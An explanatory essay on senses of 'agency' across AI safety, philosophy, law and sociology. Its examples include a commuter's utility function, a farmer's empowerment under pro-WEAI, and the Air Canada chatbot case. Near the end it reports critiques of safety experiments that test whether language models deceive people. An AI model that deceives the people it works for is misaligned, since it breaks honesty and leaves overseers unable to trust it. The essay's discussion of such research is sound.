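# What "agency" means in AI safety: the sociological sense, Dennett's intentional stance and robust agency

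## Three uses of the word "agency"

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a person or thing that has this capacity. Writers on society, minds and artificial intelligence use the word differently. Sociologists mean people's capacity to act on their own will within the limits that society sets. Writers on AI safety often mean behaviour that an observer can predict from a system's goals, which a machine could have as well. Some of them also speak of "robust agency", a more demanding condition. An argument can shift from one of these meanings to another, and the shift is easy to miss because each meaning sounds reasonable in its own setting.

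LessWrong's *Agency*, a wiki entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, defines agency in the AI safety sense as acting effectively in an environment to achieve one's goals. On this definition, the more agentic a being is, the better its goals predict its actions, because it will do whatever gives it the best chance of reaching them. The entry contrasts agency with "sphexishness" (after the digger wasp *Sphex*), which means running a stored routine whether or not it works.

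Readers objected that the description felt "Lesswrongy". They wrote that most people who talk about agency mean taking initiative and acting with intention, and don't have game theory or decision theory in mind. One reader suggested that people on the forum had got used to "robust agency", and that this stronger idea had changed what they meant by plain "agency". There is a little support for this. Another reader could not see how robust agency differed from "agency fullstop", and the same complaint appears in a comment on the forum's separate entry for robust agents. But the forum is full of programmers and could have got its definition from computer science, where agents were defined by their objectives long before the forum writer Raemon posted *Being a Robust Agent* in October 2018. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, cites a 1995 definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas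 Jennings, who describe an intelligent agent as a computing system that acts flexibly and autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives.

LessWrong writers also still use "agency" in its everyday sense. Evie Cottrell (2022), in *Agency needs nuance*, treats agency as proactiveness and intentionality, and worries that her community has turned it into a status symbol. In a comment under *Now I appreciate agency*, the writer explains the word as taking personal responsibility for making things happen, going after opportunities and taking risks. The forum puts posts on human and AI agency under one tag, which lists "Things You're Allowed to Do: At the Dentist" alongside "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents". One reader called the mixture "heartbreaking" and asked for separate pages on human and AI agency.

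The entry also distinguishes two ways of lacking agency. A rock lacks it for internal reasons, because it has no goals and cannot act. A child whom adults give no freedom lacks it for external reasons. The second example doesn't fit well with the rest of the entry, because unless the confinement is total, the child still makes small choices, and the child's goals may predict them even though the child has no prospect of achieving those goals. The definition therefore contains two tests, whether a being's goals predict its actions and whether its actions can achieve its goals, and a being can pass the first while failing the second.

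### Goals, policies and utility functions

A commuter's choice of transport illustrates what predicting an action from a goal requires. Her *goal* is to reach work on time and, if possible, dry. Her *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. On dry mornings, she cycles 90% of the time and takes the bus 10% of the time; when it rains, she always takes the bus. Her *utility function* scores each outcome by how well it meets the goal, for example 10 for arriving on time and dry, 6 for on time and wet, and 0 for late.

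Suppose that on rainy mornings the bus is late one time in five, while cycling always gets her there on time. The bus then has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against 6 for cycling in the rain, so she takes the bus. If roadworks then make the bus late half the time, its expected score falls to 5, below that of cycling. An observer who had only recorded her past policy would still predict the bus, but one who knew her utility function and had heard about the roadworks would predict the bicycle, even though no such morning had occurred before. If she knows about the delays and still takes the bus out of habit, her behaviour is sphexish.

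Or perhaps nobody has told her about the roadworks. The bus is then a sensible choice given what she believes, and an observer who looks only at her goal will predict her action wrongly. Goals predict actions only together with beliefs, and the LessWrong definition leaves the beliefs unstated.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the definition of a rational agent from the standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Such an agent selects the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The performance measure plays the same role as the commuter's scores. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe what computer scientists call the agent function as a mapping from what the system perceives to what it does, which is a policy without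 the probabilities. Russell and Norvig also distinguish agents that pursue a goal from agents that maximise a utility function, as Botti explains. The commuter's scores can settle whether to arrive wet for certain or gamble on the bus, which the goal of being on time and dry cannot settle alone.

### Prediction, society and robustness

Once beliefs are included, the AI safety use of "agency" comes very close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternatives are the *design stance*, which predicts a system from what its makers designed it to do, and the *physical stance*, which predicts it from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Botti's summary of Dennett's 1971 paper "Intentional Systems" uses the example of a thermostat. A thermostat may have no literal beliefs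 or desires, but someone who treats it as wanting the room at 20 degrees and believing the room is colder will correctly expect it to switch on the heating. This leads to the *predictive sense of agency*, in which a system, whether a person, an animal or software, is an agent to the extent that its goals predict its behaviour.

*Sociological agency* is the capacity of a person or group to act on their own will and make a difference, within the limits society sets. Sociologists pair it with *structure*, the rules, resources and social positions that both limit and enable what people can do. A shop worker who wants to change the rota has more agency in this sense if she belongs to a union than if she is on a one-week contract, even if her wants, beliefs and cleverness are the same. Scholars have long disputed how structure and agency fit together. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology,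 agency gained ground in anthropology only in the 1980s, when dissatisfied scholars turned from stable, uniform "cultures" to the relation between human action and "the system". In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on that tradition to contest an assumption they find throughout AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. Writers using the predictive sense make this assumption when they ask how agentic a model is without asking what surrounds it. For a sociologist, the child with no freedom is an ordinary case of limited agency. The social meaning also appears on LessWrong, where *Agency Foundations*, a sister entry from 2023, concerns human control over the world, the forces that shape that control and the ways AI systems may deplete it.

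"Robust agency" has two meanings. In the *self-direction sense*, which comes from Raemon, a robust agent has coherent goals that it endorses on reflection, and decision procedures that keep working in new situations and among other agents. LessWrong's *Robust Agents* contrasts such an agent with people who rely on instinct or folk wisdom and with AIs built for a narrow set of goals. In the *moral-status sense*, used in AI welfare research, robust agency means pursuing goals through capacities rich enough that they might give the system moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. Raemon's sense sets a standard of competence that a person can aspire to, while welfare researchers want to know whether anyone owes the system consideration. Most people fall well short of Raemon's standard but are robust agents in the moral-status sense, and the same could be true of an AI system.

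### Agency as intentional action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a broad sense of the word that covers any cause and effect, such as acid acting on metal. It then sets out a much narrower *standard conception*, in which a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally. Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963 gave this view its modern form. Suppose someone comes home, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under another description, turning on the light. The standard conception also ties intentional action closely to acting for a reason. In this example, she turned on the light because she wanted to see and believed the switch would help.

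Many philosophers add a causal claim to get the *standard theory*, on which an action is intentional if the agent's own desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes, such as cases where a plotter's nervousness about his plan makes his hand slip and the slip carries out the plan.

Dennett and most defenders of the standard theory disagree about what must be inside an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dennett as holding that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states and agency to a system when doing so yields successful predictions. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who think this is appropriate only if the system really has internal states with the right content. If a chatbot's replies fit an imagined set of goals, a follower of Dennett has most of what they need to ascribe agency to it. A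 realist would treat the same replies as evidence, perhaps good evidence, of internal states that still have to be established. Davidson was stricter still and thought that only creatures with language could have such states, which in 1982 seemed a safe way to exclude machines and animals.

The standard theory also faces the opposite objection, that it seems too strict for simple organisms. One reply is that the theory describes a single important kind of agency, the intentional kind, and leaves room for simpler kinds. Chai and Railton (2026) build on a similar idea in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They describe a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent, provided one is clear about how limited its agency is. Instead of a single definition,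 they offer a profile of seven capacities: representing the environment, directing behaviour at goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and doing all of this without outside control. A system can score high on one and low on another. Goal-directedness, on which the LessWrong definition relies almost entirely, is one of the seven.

The standard conception is closer than LessWrong's to what the objecting readers meant by "acting with intention", but "taking initiative" is harder to place. Some philosophers locate agency in a power to initiate action, and argue that an agent can use this power spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. The readers probably meant the more ordinary difference between a person who books the meeting room and a person who waits to be told to, both of whom act intentionally.

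### Agents who act for someone else

In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the *principal*, agrees that another, the *agent*, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, give the example of an assistant whose boss says at three in the afternoon that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant pays a courier $150, although rivals charge $100 and $75. Whether the assistant had the authority to spend that much depends on whether the assistant could reasonably believe that the boss had consented to it. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably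 could, given the urgency and the lack of further instructions. The agent also owes the principal loyalty, so an agent given $10,000 to buy goods who finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference.

Economists study the same arrangement under the name *principal-agent problem*. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes their subject as the opportunities, costs and tradeoffs of delegating economic activity to an outside party. The problem arises because agents have their own interests and often know more than their principals.

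The legal sense nearly reverses the predictive one. On LessWrong's definition, a being is more agentic the better *its own* goals predict what it does. A good legal agent's conduct on the job should instead follow from the principal's goals, and the duty of loyalty exists to restrain the agent's private goals. The adjective "agentic" has also been used in opposite senses. Botti recounts that the psychologist Albert Bandura used it in 1986 for people who originate their own actions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *The word agent is ambiguous* recalls that Stanley Milgram, in analysing his obedience experiments, had used it for people who see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and so no longer feel responsible.

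"AI agent" is also the name of a kind of product. Kolt compares a language model that writes text on request to a "copilot", and an AI agent to an "autopilot", which takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out with limited human involvement. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries and book flights. Software can fit this description and still have little agency in the other senses. *The word agent is ambiguous* sorts AI agents by whom they serve and how much leeway they have. In this scheme, most companies use "agentic AI" to mean a "taskbot", which has a fixed job and a set of tools, and which well-written ordinary code could often replace. AI safety writers worry most about "freebooters", which work for themselves. Chai and Railton observe that humans still set most of the goals of present AI agents, as when a passenger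 names a driverless car's destination, while the system chooses the sub-goals and the plan. Sales of AI agents are therefore poor evidence of how many machines pursue goals of their own.

The legal writers who have looked closely at whether the product is an agent in the lawyer's sense doubt that it is. Riedl and Desai point out that software, unlike a human agent, neither agrees to the principal's control nor faces penalties for misconduct. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that such a system has no single principal of the kind the law presupposes, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what it does. The issue has already arisen in a dispute over an Air Canada chatbot, which promised a customer a discount in 2022 that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, and suggested that the chatbot was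 a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024. The defence would have been strange even if a human employee had made the promise, since agency law generally holds principals to the promises that their agents make with apparent authority.

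## Judging whether someone can act on their own will

Sociologists roughly agree on what agency is, but they agree much less on how to tell who has it. *Agency as conversion process* (Bazzani, 2022) calls agency "slippery" and one of the most controversial notions in sociology. A prisoner, or a woman who has never wanted to leave her village, may have agency according to one account but not another.

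### Getting one's way and being able to act otherwise

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, whether that probability rests on money, law, physical strength, charm or anything else. This is a definition of power rather than agency, but it comes close to the everyday idea of getting one's way. It makes power a matter of degree that depends on what would happen if somebody objected. Weber also distinguished formal consent from real freedom to refuse. He regarded both factory workers, who sign a contract, and conscripts, who do not, as subject to authority, and he noted that people may submit because they have no acceptable alternative.

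Anthony Giddens (1984), in *The Constitution of Society*, defines agency by what people are capable of doing, whatever they intend. A person is the agent of an event if they could have acted differently at any point and the event would not have happened without them. Suppose a prankster balances a coffee cup so that it will probably spill, and a guest picks it up and spills the coffee. The prankster wanted the spill and the guest did not, but Giddens says that the guest spilled the coffee. Defenders of the standard conception could agree, because the guest did intend to pick up the cup. Giddens thinks that even this minimal link to an intention is unnecessary, and that requiring it confuses who did something with how to describe it.

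An agent in Giddens's sense must be able to "make a difference", and someone who loses that ability altogether stops being an agent. Someone with "no choice" can still be an agent. For example, a man who hands his wallet to a robber has no choice in the ordinary sense, but his action isn't a reflex like blinking at a sudden movement. Giddens adds that subordinates always keep some resources for influencing their superiors, which he calls the *dialectic of control*. On this account, almost every adult is an agent almost all the time. This usefully corrects theories that treat people as puppets, but unlike with Weber's probability, we can't use it to say that a shop worker with a union behind her has more agency than one on a one-week contract.

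In *What Is Agency?* (1998), Mustafa Emirbayer and Ann Mische divide agency into three elements: reusing past habits, imagining possible futures, and making practical judgements about the present. Every action involves all three, in varying proportions. A tenant facing a rent rise might start to pay as usual, then picture a tenants' association, and decide to wait until the landlord needs the tenants' goodwill. Emirbayer and Mische count even the habitual payment as agency, because carrying out a routine takes attention and effort. Weber, by contrast, had placed purely traditional behaviour on the border between meaningful action and mere reaction.

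Their account also implies that a person's agency can grow or shrink with the setting. They cite Rose Laub Coser, who argued from her research among nursing staff that people who face many conflicting expectations have to reflect, negotiate and compromise, and so become more autonomous. If that is right, anyone who treats agency as a fixed trait will misjudge a person who has spent years in a job with one boss and one routine.

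### The dispute over structure

For Giddens, the rules and resources that make up structure exist only in people's actions and in the memories that guide those actions. People draw on the rules when they act, and by doing so they sustain them. Giddens calls this the *duality of structure*. For example, someone who speaks correct English intends to be understood, but also unintentionally helps sustain the English language.

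Margaret Archer thought that this made structure and agency impossible to study separately, a mistake she called *central conflation*. In an interview, *Contributions to realist social theory* (Archer and Morgan, 2020), she gives two reasons for keeping them apart. First, they have different properties, since a school system, unlike a person, can be centralised but can't reflect. Second, a structure exists before the actions that change it, and the changed structure comes after them. The French and English school systems that teachers had inherited by the mid-1960s had the same parts, but an English teacher could start a reform from inside a school, whereas most change in France had to go through national politics.

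Some critics ask why structure should count as a cause if it works only through people. Archer replies that the wires in her house deliver the electricity, but nobody concludes that the national grid is irrelevant to her lights. Others side with Giddens. Piiroinen (2014), in *For "Central Conflation"*, defends the view that individuals and society depend on each other too closely for Archer's dualism, and le Boutillier (2008), in *Dualism and duality*, argues that she lacks the proof she needs that structures exist in their own right. *Morphogenesis in Complex Adaptive Sociocultural Systems* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that it is sometimes appropriate to distinguish structures from actors for analysis, as Giddens himself occasionally does, but that Archer's stronger separation is indefensible.

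The weaker distinction is enough to judge a particular case. We can list the obstacles a person faces at a given time, before she responds to them, without deciding whether those obstacles exist independently of the people who enforce them.

### Five questions about one person

Salma, a hypothetical farmer, grows vegetables on a plot she owns jointly with her husband. A trader comes to the farm and pays a low price for the vegetables.

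*What does she want?* She wants to sell the vegetables herself in the market town and spend the takings on her daughter's schooling. The answer has to be this specific because people have agency over some things and not others. It should come from her, preferably when she is alone. Weber's definition of action includes passive acquiescence, so an observer who sees her sell to the trader every week can't infer that she likes the arrangement.

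*Which options are open to her?* She can sell the vegetables to the trader, send them with her husband, take the bus or let them rot. In an influential 1999 account of women's empowerment, the economist Naila Kabeer required that alternatives exist and that the person can see them, so a bus Salma has never heard of doesn't add to her agency this week.

*What resources does Salma have?* She has the plot, a phone on which she can check prices, and a savings group that lends her money. Her skills count too. William Sewell, in *A Theory of Structure*, treats agency largely as the ability of people with resources to apply a familiar way of doing things in a new setting. Salma would do this if she used the bookkeeping she learned in the savings group to run a market stall.

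*Who can stop her, and what would she lose by going anyway?* Salma's husband might forbid the trip, and the trader might call in a debt. If she could still go, perhaps with other women from the group, she has a good deal of power in Weber's sense. If she would lose her home by going, her freedom is only formal. Between these cases, she can usually bargain with her husband, because he depends on her work in his fields. He might also sell the vegetables for her, exactly as she wishes. In 1985, the economist Amartya Sen called this *effective power*, where things go as a person would choose, and distinguished it from controlling them directly. Both are worth recording, since Salma would lose her effective power as soon as her husband changed his mind.

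*Is the wish her own?* The other questions don't cover where her wish came from. If other people have shaped it to suit themselves, she may be free to act on it and still do only what they would have made her do anyway.

The result should be a statement such as "Salma can sell in town over the trader's objection but not over her husband's", because "Salma has agency" is too vague to check.

### Adaptive preferences

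Suppose Salma instead says she doesn't want to go to town, because a market is no place for a woman. The first four questions then give a reassuring result, because she wants to stay at home and nobody is stopping her. But she may have stopped wanting the trip because she could never make it. Philosophers call such wants *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

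Sen used a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, to illustrate how far people can adjust. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen took the gap as a sign that the widows had learned to expect little. The example is about how people see their health rather than what they want, but the same adjustment could hide a lack of agency. The more completely a restriction has shaped someone's wants, the less often she will run up against it and the freer she will look.

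Elster suggested a way to detect the adjustment. If a person prefers the city while she lives there, the country once she moves, and the city again when she returns, her preferences are probably changing to match her options. Someone who has learned from trying both should not switch back so easily. For Salma, one could look at what she did in a month when her husband was away, or at what her neighbours chose once a few women had started going to town. This evidence is only suggestive, since a neighbour who changes her mind may just be adapting to a new custom.

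There are also innocent explanations. Salma may dislike crowds. She may want to go but be hiding it, like the Malay villagers in James Scott's studies, cited by Emirbayer and Mische, who disguised their dissent behind outward compliance. Or she may have made a bargain. In 2002, Uma Narayan discussed women in Delhi who resented parts of veiling and seclusion but kept to them partly for the standing they brought. A woman in this position is acting on her own will, though under bad terms, so treating her as brainwashed would be inaccurate and insulting.

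A deeper difficulty is that everyone's wants are shaped by their surroundings. This is true of a surgeon's daughter who wants to be a surgeon, yet few people would say that her ambition isn't her own. So a restricted upbringing can't be enough to disqualify a want. Serene Khader proposed in 2011 that adapted preferences are a problem when they conflict with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions hostile to it, and would probably change under better conditions and scrutiny. The daughter's ambition isn't a problem by this standard, but the standard relies on a view about what is good for people, and Khader herself doubted that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. Asking the person doesn't fully solve the problem either, because, as Weber warned, people's conscious motives can hide their real ones even from themselves.

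It therefore seems best to keep the answer to the fifth question separate, because it affects which action is called for. If she can do what she wants but there is reason to doubt that the want is hers, somebody might show her the alternatives. If she can't do what she wants, they should remove the obstacle. An outsider isn't entitled to choose for her in either case.

### Measuring agency in surveys

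Survey researchers, who have to ask these questions of thousands of people, took their concepts largely from Sen and Kabeer. Sen defined agency freedom as what a person is free to do and achieve in pursuit of whatever goals or values they regard as important. Kabeer described agency as the ability to define one's goals and act on them, and distinguished it from the resources that come before it and the achievements that follow. She counted bargaining, deception and resistance as agency, along with formal decisions.

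The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, launched in 2012, turns these ideas into a score. Its version for development projects, pro-WEAI, covers three kinds of agency: intrinsic (a person's sense of her own worth and rights), instrumental (her power to get things done) and collective (what she can do with others). According to the glossary of the International Food Policy Research Institute, IFPRI (2025), a person counts as empowered if she reaches an adequate level in at least eight of ten equally weighted indicators. Salma, who in the end sends her vegetables with her husband, might answer as follows.

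| Type of agency | Indicator | Salma's answer | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Autonomy in income | Spends money according to her own values | Yes |
| Intrinsic | Self-efficacy | Confident that she can solve problems | Yes |
| Intrinsic | Attitudes to domestic violence | Thinks a husband may hit a wife who goes out without telling him | No |
| Instrumental | Input in productive decisions | Decides with her husband what to plant | Yes |
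| Instrumental | Ownership of land and other assets | Owns the plot jointly | Yes |
| Instrumental | Access to and decisions on financial services | Borrows from the savings group and decides how to use the loan | Yes |
| Instrumental | Control over use of income | Has a real say in spending | Yes |
| Instrumental | Work balance | Works 12 hours a day, including housework | No |
| Instrumental | Visiting important locations | Hardly ever leaves the village | No |
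| Collective | Group membership | Active in the savings group | Yes |

She is inadequate in three indicators, so her disempowerment score is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. This is above the 0.2 cut-off, so the index classes her as disempowered, though one more adequate answer would have reversed the result.

The pilot version of pro-WEAI had twelve indicators, and a person had to pass at least nine to count as empowered. The two extra indicators covered respect within the household and membership of influential groups. If Salma had passed both and her results on the other ten had stayed the same, she would have reached nine. The cut-off is a convention, and for people near it the list of failed indicators is more informative than the label.

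Researchers use the individual scores to compare groups. Suppose 40% of the women in a project are empowered and the others are adequate in 60% of the indicators on average. The group's score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. A second component, the Gender Parity Index (IFPRI 2021), compares each woman with the man in her household. If half the households fall short of parity by an average of 20%, the parity index is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The overall index weights the group's score at 90% and parity at 10%, which gives 0.774.

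Most of the indicators concern options, resources and control. The one on visiting locations records how often a woman goes out, so a woman who stays at home by choice gets the same score as one whose husband forbids her to leave. "Autonomy in income" comes closest to measuring whether what a woman wants is her own. The interviewer describes people who have different reasons for how they use their income, such as being forced to, wanting others' approval or thinking it right, and the respondent says how much she resembles each person. This can detect pressure she is aware of, but a woman who has sincerely adopted the rules that confine her will be counted as autonomous.

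When Hazel Malapit and colleagues asked people in Bangladesh and Uganda how they understood the original index, the questions on autonomy were among the most troublesome. A shortened version of the index dropped them, and pro-WEAI brought autonomy back with the short descriptions. In 2018, Greg Seymour and Amber Peterman compared answers about who makes decisions with answers about autonomy in Bangladesh and Ghana. The link between deciding alone or jointly and feeling more autonomous varied with the country, the respondent's sex and the kind of decision, so counting who decides is a poor substitute for asking why. Kate Ambler and colleagues found that husbands and wives in Bangladesh often disagreed about who owned things and who made decisions, so a household's result can depend on whom the interviewer asks.

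The index can still show that the women in a project lack free time or credit, which a single question about "empowerment" would miss. But it was built to compare groups, and there is only weak evidence that one woman's total measures how much agency she has. Researchers are still trying other measures. IFPRI's *Applying the Women's Empowerment Metric in National Statistical Systems* describes a newer metric for national statistics, presented at the United Nations in March 2025, which has 12 indicators in four domains. The MAGNET initiative has tested survey tools in 18 countries. According to IFPRI, these tools cover three dimensions: a person's sense of control, control over assets, and goal-setting and decision-making.

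### A will of one's own

All five questions assume that Salma has a will distinct from those of the people around her. Some sociologists disagree with this assumption. Emirbayer's *Manifesto for a Relational Sociology* (1997) opposes approaches that start with already formed things or persons and then add the relations between them. On a relational view, Salma's wish to pay for her daughter's schooling is part of her life as a mother, wife and member of a savings group, and there is no Salma prior to these relationships whose "real" wish the researcher could uncover.

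This objection is strong against a crude version of the fifth question, in which a want counts as one's own only if nobody else influenced it, but it doesn't eliminate the individual's role. Emirbayer and Mische reject the idea of the will as a kind of inner substance and describe the self as an internal conversation, which is itself relational. Yet they also say that a person's capacity for agency must originate in the workings of the self, not in social contexts. Archer gives this inner conversation even more weight. She argues that people in much the same circumstances act differently, and that the explanation must include what matters to them. Her interviews suggested that the way people reflect is closely related to how dense and lasting their ties to family and friends are, but she described those ties as strongly influencing reflection without determining it.

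Another objection is that the procedure looks at one person when the agent may be a group. Salma alone may be unable to get the trader to raise his price, but thirty growers who refuse to sell to him could do it within a week. Only one of the ten pro-WEAI indicators concerns groups, and it records whether she belongs to one, which is a poor measure of what the group can do. The first four questions apply to the growers' association with little change. The fifth becomes a question about how the association reaches its decisions and whether members who disagree can speak up or leave. Emirbayer and Mische admit that organisations fit awkwardly into their theory, which grounds agency in selves.

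The anthropologist Saba Mahmood made the most far-reaching objection in *Politics of Piety* (2005), a study of women in Cairo's mosque movement. These women deliberately reshaped their own conduct and feelings to become modest and obedient to God. An observer who looks for agency only in resistance would find little of it in them. Mahmood argued that subordination can itself create capacities for action. If so, Salma's belief that a market is no place for a woman is not in itself evidence against her agency. A better test would be whether she can question the belief, interpret it in her own way or give it up, and what would happen to her if she did.

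## Finding out who is treated as an agent

The questions about Salma are about things that a person has, such as options, resources and a will of her own. Some social scientists think that agency is a status people give one another when they ask for explanations, hand out blame or accept promises, rather than something inside the individual. This status is called *attributed agency*. Suppose a ten-year-old breaks a neighbour's window. Her abilities are the same whatever the neighbour does next, but if he asks her why she did it, instead of going straight to her parents, he treats her as someone who can answer for her actions. She may have this status among her friends but not with the neighbour.

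### Actors, quantities and licences

The French sociologist Bruno Latour was a leading proponent of *actor-network theory*, which studies people and objects together as parts of one network and treats anything that affects what happens as an actor. In 2005, he wrote that if only humans with intentions can act, it is hard to see how a hammer, a cat or a door closer could. A door closer counts as an actor in his theory because it saves people from having to remember to shut the door and makes it harder for those with weak arms to get in. It isn't an agent in Giddens's sense, though, because it can't act otherwise.

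Latour's definition suits researchers who want to trace everything that contributed to an outcome. It is less useful for deciding who has agency, because under it almost everything does. It also differs from attributed agency, since the door closer has the same effect on people who have never noticed it. Timaite and Castelle share the sociologist Monica Casper's 1994 objection that giving agency to nonhumans can hide the power and accountability of the humans around them. For example, if the door knocks a child over, treating the door closer as an agent can hide the responsibility of the person who chose its spring.

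Some newer work in Latour's tradition focuses more on how people divide credit. *Reassembling Agency* (2025), an article about AI in science, turns agency into a verb, "agencing", to describe how scientists debate and arrange what humans and machines each do. It presents AI as a continuation of long-standing scientific practice.

The linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn wrote in 2001 that it isn't useful to talk of having "more", "less" or "no" agency, because agency isn't a measurable quantity. She wanted researchers to study how agency takes shape in particular times and places. Grammar can offer clues about whom a speaker regards as the doer. In some languages, including Samoan, speakers can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". English speakers can leave out the doer, as in "the window got broken".

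Taken literally, Ahearn's objection would rule out pro-WEAI, and even the remark that a shop worker has more agency with a union behind her. That goes too far, since the union may enable her to refuse a shift she couldn't refuse before. The objection is stronger against adding up different kinds of agency, because a woman who can refuse a shift but can't leave a violent husband doesn't have a middling amount of agency.

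The sociologists Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, define agency as a "socially granted license to issue actions", which people acquire and monitor in their dealings with one another. They ask how people tell agents from non-agents, and under what conditions people start treating AI systems as agents. They distinguish types of agent by the abilities that others attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks. They also note that not everyone can grant the licence. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal decided who paid based on its own view of the chatbot, not the airline's. Sometimes the licence is literal, as in California, which has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate within set limits.

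One serious difficulty with making agency *only* a status is that we could never say that a society had overlooked an agent. Before the American Civil War, courts in the slave states punished enslaved people for crimes but generally refused to hear them testify against white people. They imposed the obligations of an agent and withheld the entitlements. But an enslaved woman who planned an escape needed foresight and nerve, which no court had granted her. A defender of the status view could reply that her fellow fugitives recognised her as an agent, but they presumably did so because they had noticed her abilities.

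The other difficulty is that granting a status is itself an action, so somebody must be able to act before anyone has the status. Even if the practice developed gradually, as money did, with people coming to recognise one another at the same time, they would first have needed some capacity to respond to one another. It seems better to treat attributed agency as a real and important social fact that exists alongside people's abilities.

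### What Timaite and Castelle found in AI research

Timaite and Castelle use the status view to criticise how AI researchers have defined agents since the mid-1990s. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "AI agent" and "language agent" and examined the most-cited results. They then traced citations back to the works that a definition came from and forward to the works that had adopted it. They chose a few definitions as exemplary, including some from robotics.

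They judged each definition with a grid adapted from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. The grid records whether a definition places agency in an individual or spreads it over several people and things, such as a self-driving car, the person behind its wheel and its manufacturer. It also covers *flexibility*, which consists of controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something and anticipating how others will react, and *accountability*, which consists of praise and blame from others and the right and the duty to act in a certain way.

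The published grid contains six definitions from 1993 to 1997, all of which include control and design. Only the one by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of several interacting agents, includes anticipation or any kind of accountability. In his account, an agent that benefits from another's action may have to return the favour. None of the six includes praise and blame or the right to act. Five place agency entirely in the individual, and Castelfranchi's does so in part. Computer scientists knew of an alternative, "ascriptive" approach, in which one person's intelligent agent may be another person's dumb one. Jeffrey Bradshaw described it in his 1997 introduction to software agents, but noted that many researchers found a list of properties more acceptable.

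Timaite and Castelle find that many writers on language models still treat agency as a feature of the model. They are more critical of safety researchers who test whether models deceive people. Some of these researchers tell a model that it wants to achieve an aim that requires deceit. Timaite and Castelle object that these researchers have already treated the model as an agent with aims and duties, and compare them to the witch-doctors of the Azande, a Central African people, who used divination to find a hidden culprit. The criticism is fair if the instruction supplies both the aim and the deceit, because the experiment then shows little more than that the model can follow instructions. It is much weaker if a model deceives someone when nobody has suggested deceit.

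They themselves sympathize with Kockelman, who argues that a language model has access to the words around a word but hardly any access to the things words refer to. They acknowledge that he was discussing models without outside software. An AI agent that runs a program and reads the error message has more contact with the world than those models do.

They conclude that the AI researchers' idea of agency is incoherent. This follows only if accountability is essential to agency, as they say of the 1990s definitions, and most of the researchers never accepted that premise. A definition of "driver" can leave out insurance and still be coherent, though an insurer would want a different one. Six hand-picked definitions also can't show how common the individualist view is. The grid does show that some of the field's most influential definitions describe what an agent can do and leave out who is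 accountable for it.

### Whether the word shifts the blame

Timaite and Castelle also think that talk of increasingly agentic models is convenient for companies that may later want to avoid blame, because it directs attention to an opaque neural network and away from the people who built and sold it. They warn of "agency washing", in which a company escapes liability because the law treats its AI agent as a person. They consider such legal personhood unlikely in the near future, and would prefer regulators to license AI agents and decide in advance who is responsible for them. The website AI Myths had similarly complained that headlines such as "AI can now design cities" leave out the people who use the software.

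Their main example of the individualist view is Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who avoid a yes-or-no definition and name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency:

- *Underspecification* is how far the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in.
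- *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, pick out the relevant papers, read them and write the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues say they are autonomous but lack agency.

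Chan and colleagues deny that any of this moves responsibility from people to machines. A company can be responsible for a system that acts on its behalf, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They chose the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They agree with AI Myths that talk of AI agency can hide human labour and choices, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that people who rule out machine agency in advance won't notice when they are giving up their own. It would be unfair to read their paper as an excuse for developers, though Timaite and Castelle could still reply that a company's lawyers may borrow the vocabulary and leave out the caveats.

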